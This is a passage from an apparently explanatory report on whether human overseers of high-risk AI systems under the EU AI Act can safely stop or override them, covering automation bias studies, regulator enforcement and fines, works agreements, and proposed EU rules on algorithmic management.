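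Hospital staff often have no right to override a system. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 on a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, an American union. About a quarter said that a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of these, 17% said they could override the decision, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

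The newspaper also interviewed a cancer nurse in California who had received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure it was wrong but followed the hospital's protocol and took blood for testing. She could have overridden the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. Her account is a clear example of fear of the employer rather than automation bias, because she did not believe the alert. But this is one nurse's account, and the survey comes from a union that campaigns on the use of AI in hospitals. Both describe past events in American hospitals, where the AI Act does not apply.

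Clinicians can also be very ready to override prescribing software when it warns them about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Dismissing an alert is a normal part of prescribing and usually needs nobody's approval. This suggests that people use a power to override much more when it is easy to do so. It does not show that they use it well, since a doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may also dismiss an important one.

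### When the overseer trusts the machine too much

Automation bias can affect people who have the authority and expertise to disagree. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a brief explanation that was easy to understand.

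These experiments are also old, and current medical systems may make fewer mistakes, but that would not necessarily make oversight easier. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails, so an overseer of a very reliable insulin pump might be slower to notice a dangerous dose.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do this effectively. The criticism is broader than automation bias, and it applies to the AI Act to the extent that the Act relies on overseers to notice problems. A stronger right to reject the AI's suggestions would not have helped the radiologists, because they were already free to reject the wrong ones.

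Fear and over-trust can be hard to tell apart, because both lead an employee to leave the machine's result unchanged. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed with the system, trusted it too much or worried about the consequences of contradicting it, and the figure alone doesn't show which. The Polish override rates are just as ambiguous on their own, but evidence that the advisers doubted the algorithm makes over-trust an unlikely explanation there.

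For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests having people record their own judgment before they see the system's result, as a way to detect automation bias. Suppose the personnel officer marks an applicant as suitable, then sees a low score and rejects them. The officer may have believed the score, or may have expected trouble for contradicting it. Comparing the two judgments shows that the officer's decision changed, but finding out why would probably take a confidential conversation without the head of personnel in the room.

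## How the overseer's position can be enforced or strengthened

An overseer who is afraid to use the stop function can rarely change that alone. But a regulator can act against the employer, and national laws or collective agreements can give overseers rights that the AI Act does not.

### Complaining to the regulator

Under Article 85, the personnel officer, a rejected applicant or a trade union can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. A union does not have to name the overseer who gave it the facts, but if the company has only one overseer, the head of personnel will probably guess who it was.

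The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not require it to investigate each one or tell the complainant the outcome. Data protection law does require authorities to tell complainants about the progress or outcome, and complainants can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. An overseer who wants a reply therefore has another reason to use the authority's whistleblowing channel.

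The authority can also act without a complaint. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, it can demand documents, inspect a company without notice and order the company to end a breach. Such an order could help the officer more than a fine, because it could require the hiring company to ensure that somebody on duty is able and allowed to stop the software. The authority could order this even without evidence of discrimination, but it could not require the company to give the role to this particular officer.

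If the AI Office supervises the company instead, the amending regulation the EU adopted in July 2026 lets the Office act on an Article 85 complaint and question staff during an inspection. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. If the company offers commitments, such as never restarting the software without written reasons, the Office can make them binding.

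Under the same regulation, equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents that companies keep under the Act. The authority must obtain them from the deployer where necessary. An equality body helping a rejected applicant could use this to get the software's logs.

### What a fine can and cannot do

A company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine under Article 99(4) of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, normally whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, and the July 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's marked copy extend this to "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger firms.

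| Invented company | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized firm | €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €3 million |
| Larger company | €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| Multinational | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

Actual fines may be much lower, and member states can also provide for warnings. Article 99(7) lists the factors regulators must consider, and several depend on how the company treated its overseer. A written ban on using the stop function suggests that the breach was intentional. If the head of personnel kept the software running to save money on temporary staff, the saving counts as a financial benefit. A company that reported the problem itself and helped to fix it has a good argument for a smaller fine. One that tells the regulator that the officer's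 stop was "maintenance" risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving misleading information.

The officer does not receive any of the fine. Nor does the fine cancel a disciplinary warning, restore the officer's oversight role or replace lost wages, so the officer still needs the labour court for those. It may also come long after the officer has left the company. The regulator's findings could help in court, though. If the regulator has established that nobody at the company was allowed to stop the software, the company will find it hard to argue that the officer disobeyed a lawful order.

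In the EU's own institutions, the maximum fine for a breach of this kind is only €750,000. But complainants have a stronger position there, because Article 100 requires the EDPS to involve them closely in the proceedings.

### What a regulator could use as evidence

An inspector would probably start with the overseer's written mandate. If it allows the overseer to "raise concerns" but not to stop the software, and nobody else can stop it either, the mandate itself shows a breach. If it does include a power to stop the software, the inspector should check that the overseer's user account has the permissions to do so.

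The logs can show whether managers respected the officer's power to stop the software. Suppose the officer stopped it eleven times in five months, and a manager restarted it within ten minutes each time. Nobody can check a month of rejections in ten minutes, so the pattern would suggest that the officer had no authority in practice. A single quick restart would be much weaker evidence, since the manager may already have known the explanation.

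The Act doesn't require a company to give reasons for restarting the software. But if the officer's evidence suggests a risk, the company must deal with it, and without recorded reasons it will struggle to show that it did. Standard phrases such as "checked, no issue found" are only slightly better, because the inspector can compare them with the rejection figures.

Logs that show no stops are the hardest to interpret. The system may have worked well, or the overseer may have been too afraid to stop it. The inspector would have to interview overseers without their managers present and ask how long any requests for approval to stop the system took. Deployers need only keep the automatic logs for six months, so if someone complains a year after the events, the logs may already be gone.

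### Room for better national rules

According to Recital 1 of the AI Act, the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to. An employer might therefore object that a national law letting overseers stop a system is a forbidden restriction. Article 2(11) largely answers this objection, because it allows national rules that are more favourable to workers "in respect of the use of AI systems by employers". An employed overseer is a worker, and a right to stop the employer's system concerns its use. The argument is weaker for freelance overseers, who may not count as workers.

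Article 2(11) gives the overseer no rights until a legislature or the parties to a collective agreement use it. A law that only forbade dismissing overseers probably would not need Article 2(11), since protection from dismissal is mostly a national matter.

Some countries have begun to legislate on AI at work. Italy's 2025 AI law leaves medical decisions to doctors and the interpretation of the law to judges, which strengthens their power to override a system's suggestions. It gives other employees mainly a right to be told about the AI that their employer uses. Greece's government put a bill before parliament in November 2026 with rules on AI in the labour market. According to enikos.gr's *Βουλή*, the bill would make human oversight of algorithmic management on labour platforms compulsory, but the article describes no power for overseers to stop a system. No member state appears to have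 given overseers in ordinary companies both a power to stop a system and protection from dismissal for using that power.

### What employers must tell their staff

The employer's duty under Article 26(7) to inform staff about a high-risk system does little for overseers. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) points out that this duty and human oversight are all the AI Act requires of employers in this area. Employers don't have to consult anyone, explain who can stop the system or report how often someone has stopped it.

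The duty to inform workers may not apply to the recruitment software, because outside applicants are not yet the company's workers. If employees also use the software to apply for promotion, the company has to inform them and their representatives.

National rules on consulting staff often go further. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a French company to suspend its new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. The staff representatives thus obtained a temporary stop that no individual employee could have ordered. In Germany, a works council that has to assess the introduction or use of AI can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

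### What an agreement could add

A works agreement or collective agreement could fill most of the gaps in Article 26. These are possible clauses for the hiring company:

| Subject | Possible clause | Effect in the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | The overseer on duty may halt the software on a documented suspicion, without approval | The head of personnel can't forbid stops in advance |
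| Restart | Someone without a stake in the deadline checks the evidence and gives written reasons within one working day | The head of personnel can't simply switch the software back on |
| Protection | The company may not dismiss, discipline or replace an overseer for a stop in good faith | The company can't respond by choosing a more obedient colleague |
| Review | The works council receives a list of all stops and restarts every three months | Repeated restarts without good reasons come to light |

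The ban on replacing an overseer for stopping the system matters most, but the clause should allow replacement for other reasons, such as a lack of competence. It could also put the burden of proof on the company if it replaces an overseer shortly after they stop the system.

In Germany, an overseer cannot sign away rights under a works agreement without the works council's consent, even at a manager's request. The company and the works council may also agree that dismissals need the council's approval, with a conciliation board to settle disputes, and they could limit this requirement to overseers. The council cannot force the company to accept such a clause, and a company that does accept it can normally terminate the agreement later with three months' notice. The works council does not represent senior executives, so the agreement would not protect one appointed as overseer.

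The best-known European agreement in this field is the framework agreement on digitalisation, which the main European employers' organisations and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed in June 2020. It commits them to the principle that humans stay in control of AI at work, and provides that workers affected by AI in personnel decisions can ask for human intervention. Unlike the clauses in the table, it gives the overseer no power to stop a system and no special protection. National unions and employers have to put it into practice, so it does not by itself bind the hiring company.

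### Proposals for a new EU law

In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, the use of software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The annex to Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) sets out what the law should contain. Employers would have to consult staff representatives on new systems that directly affect matters such as pay or working time, including how humans oversee those systems. A person would always have to take decisions on hiring and dismissal. Labour inspectorates would supervise the systems alongside other authorities.

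The most important recommendation for overseers is that their authority should include "the authority to override automated decisions". This would settle one doubt about Article 26(2), but the recommendation does not mention stopping a whole system. Workers or their representatives could ask the employer to review a system they had reason to think was biased, but the employer would decide whether to stop using it.

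Another recommendation would protect "workers exercising their rights" from retaliation and dismissal. This may not cover an overseer who halts the software, for the same reason that the German ban on reprisals may not. The Platform Work Directive expressly protects overseers, and the Parliament could have copied that wording.

The Parliament cannot propose the law itself, but the Commission must answer its request. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission said it would respond with a legislative act after consulting employers and unions. The Commission plans to do this through the Quality Jobs Act, a broader initiative on working conditions. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas and says a proposal will follow by the end of the year. The Commission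 says it aims to make decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to reduce excessive monitoring. Both aims concern the people whom software manages, and the page does not mention the position of overseers.

The consultation closed on 28 September 2026. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* reports that, at the end of November, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December.

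Even a good proposal would take years to help the personnel officer. The deadline for national laws under the Platform Work Directive was set five years after the Commission proposed it in December 2021. A law on algorithmic management would probably cover the personnel officer, because the Parliament wants it to include recruitment. But it would leave out many other overseers, such as a loan officer who oversees credit scoring or a nurse who oversees an insulin pump, because those systems don't manage workers.

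The Commission's guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 could come sooner, although the amended Act sets no deadline for them. They would help overseers if they explained when an approval requirement makes a stop come too late, or how many unexplained restarts amount to a denial of authority. Member states must take the guidelines into account when they enforce penalties, so a clear example could influence regulators. Unions and employers will have a chance to argue for their preferred wording. The European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026), a reply to the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, notes that such guidelines go through extensive public consultation and that the Commission has approached both sides.

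### What unions and employers want

In its formal reply to the first consultation, the ETUC calls for a binding EU law on algorithmic management (ETUC, 2026). IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reports that when the second consultation opened in July, the ETUC welcomed the choice of subjects but found the proposals too weak. The ETUC objected in particular that the Commission often lists non-legislative measures as an option.

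Social Europe's article goes further, calling for a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. The AI Act already has such a duty for high-risk systems, but a new law could extend it to simpler scheduling or monitoring software that does not count as AI. The article also argues that staff need a right to negotiate over these systems, because hearing about one shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence.

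Employers' organisations are more cautious. SGI Europe, which represents providers of public services, accepts in its reply, *First phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU*, that digital tools raise issues of transparency and human oversight, and points out that existing laws make employers directly responsible as deployers. Otto's *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie* reports that the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan found the Commission's account of AI at work balanced. Polish businesses worried much more about planned rules on subcontracting.

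SGI Europe is right that the employer already has duties, but those duties do not establish whether an overseer can keep the software off or keep their job. A company could accept this and still have good reasons to oppose giving its overseers more power.

One objection to letting overseers stop a system is that a mistaken stop can delay a hiring round, and in a bank or a factory the losses could be far larger. The company can limit these losses by capping how long a stop lasts. If the overseer can halt the software for one working day, after which somebody else must decide and give reasons, a mistake delays work by at most a day. A day may be too long for a system on which people's safety depends, so the limits have to vary. The evidence from Polish job centres and the Chevron refinery also suggests that employees with the power to intervene are often reluctant to use it, which makes frequent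 needless stops unlikely.

A second objection is that the company answers for the result. It pays the fines and compensation, so it wants the last word. This is a strong argument against giving one employee a permanent veto, but a weak one against requiring the company to give reasons, since a company that accepts responsibility for restarting the software should be able to explain why it did so.

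Employers may also fear that an officer who expects to be dismissed for poor work could stop the software to gain protection. A clause limited to stops made in good faith, with a documented suspicion, would exclude most such cases, and the company could still dismiss the officer if it could prove the poor work. There would be some disputes about motive, as there already are with whistleblowers.

Small companies have the best case against new procedures, because a firm with one personnel officer may have nobody to review a decision to stop the software except the manager who wants it back on. Writing down the reasons for restarting it would still take that manager only a few minutes. Some employers may welcome the procedures, since 49% of those in an October 2026 EU survey that Social Europe cites did not trust AI or algorithmic systems with decisions about their workforce.
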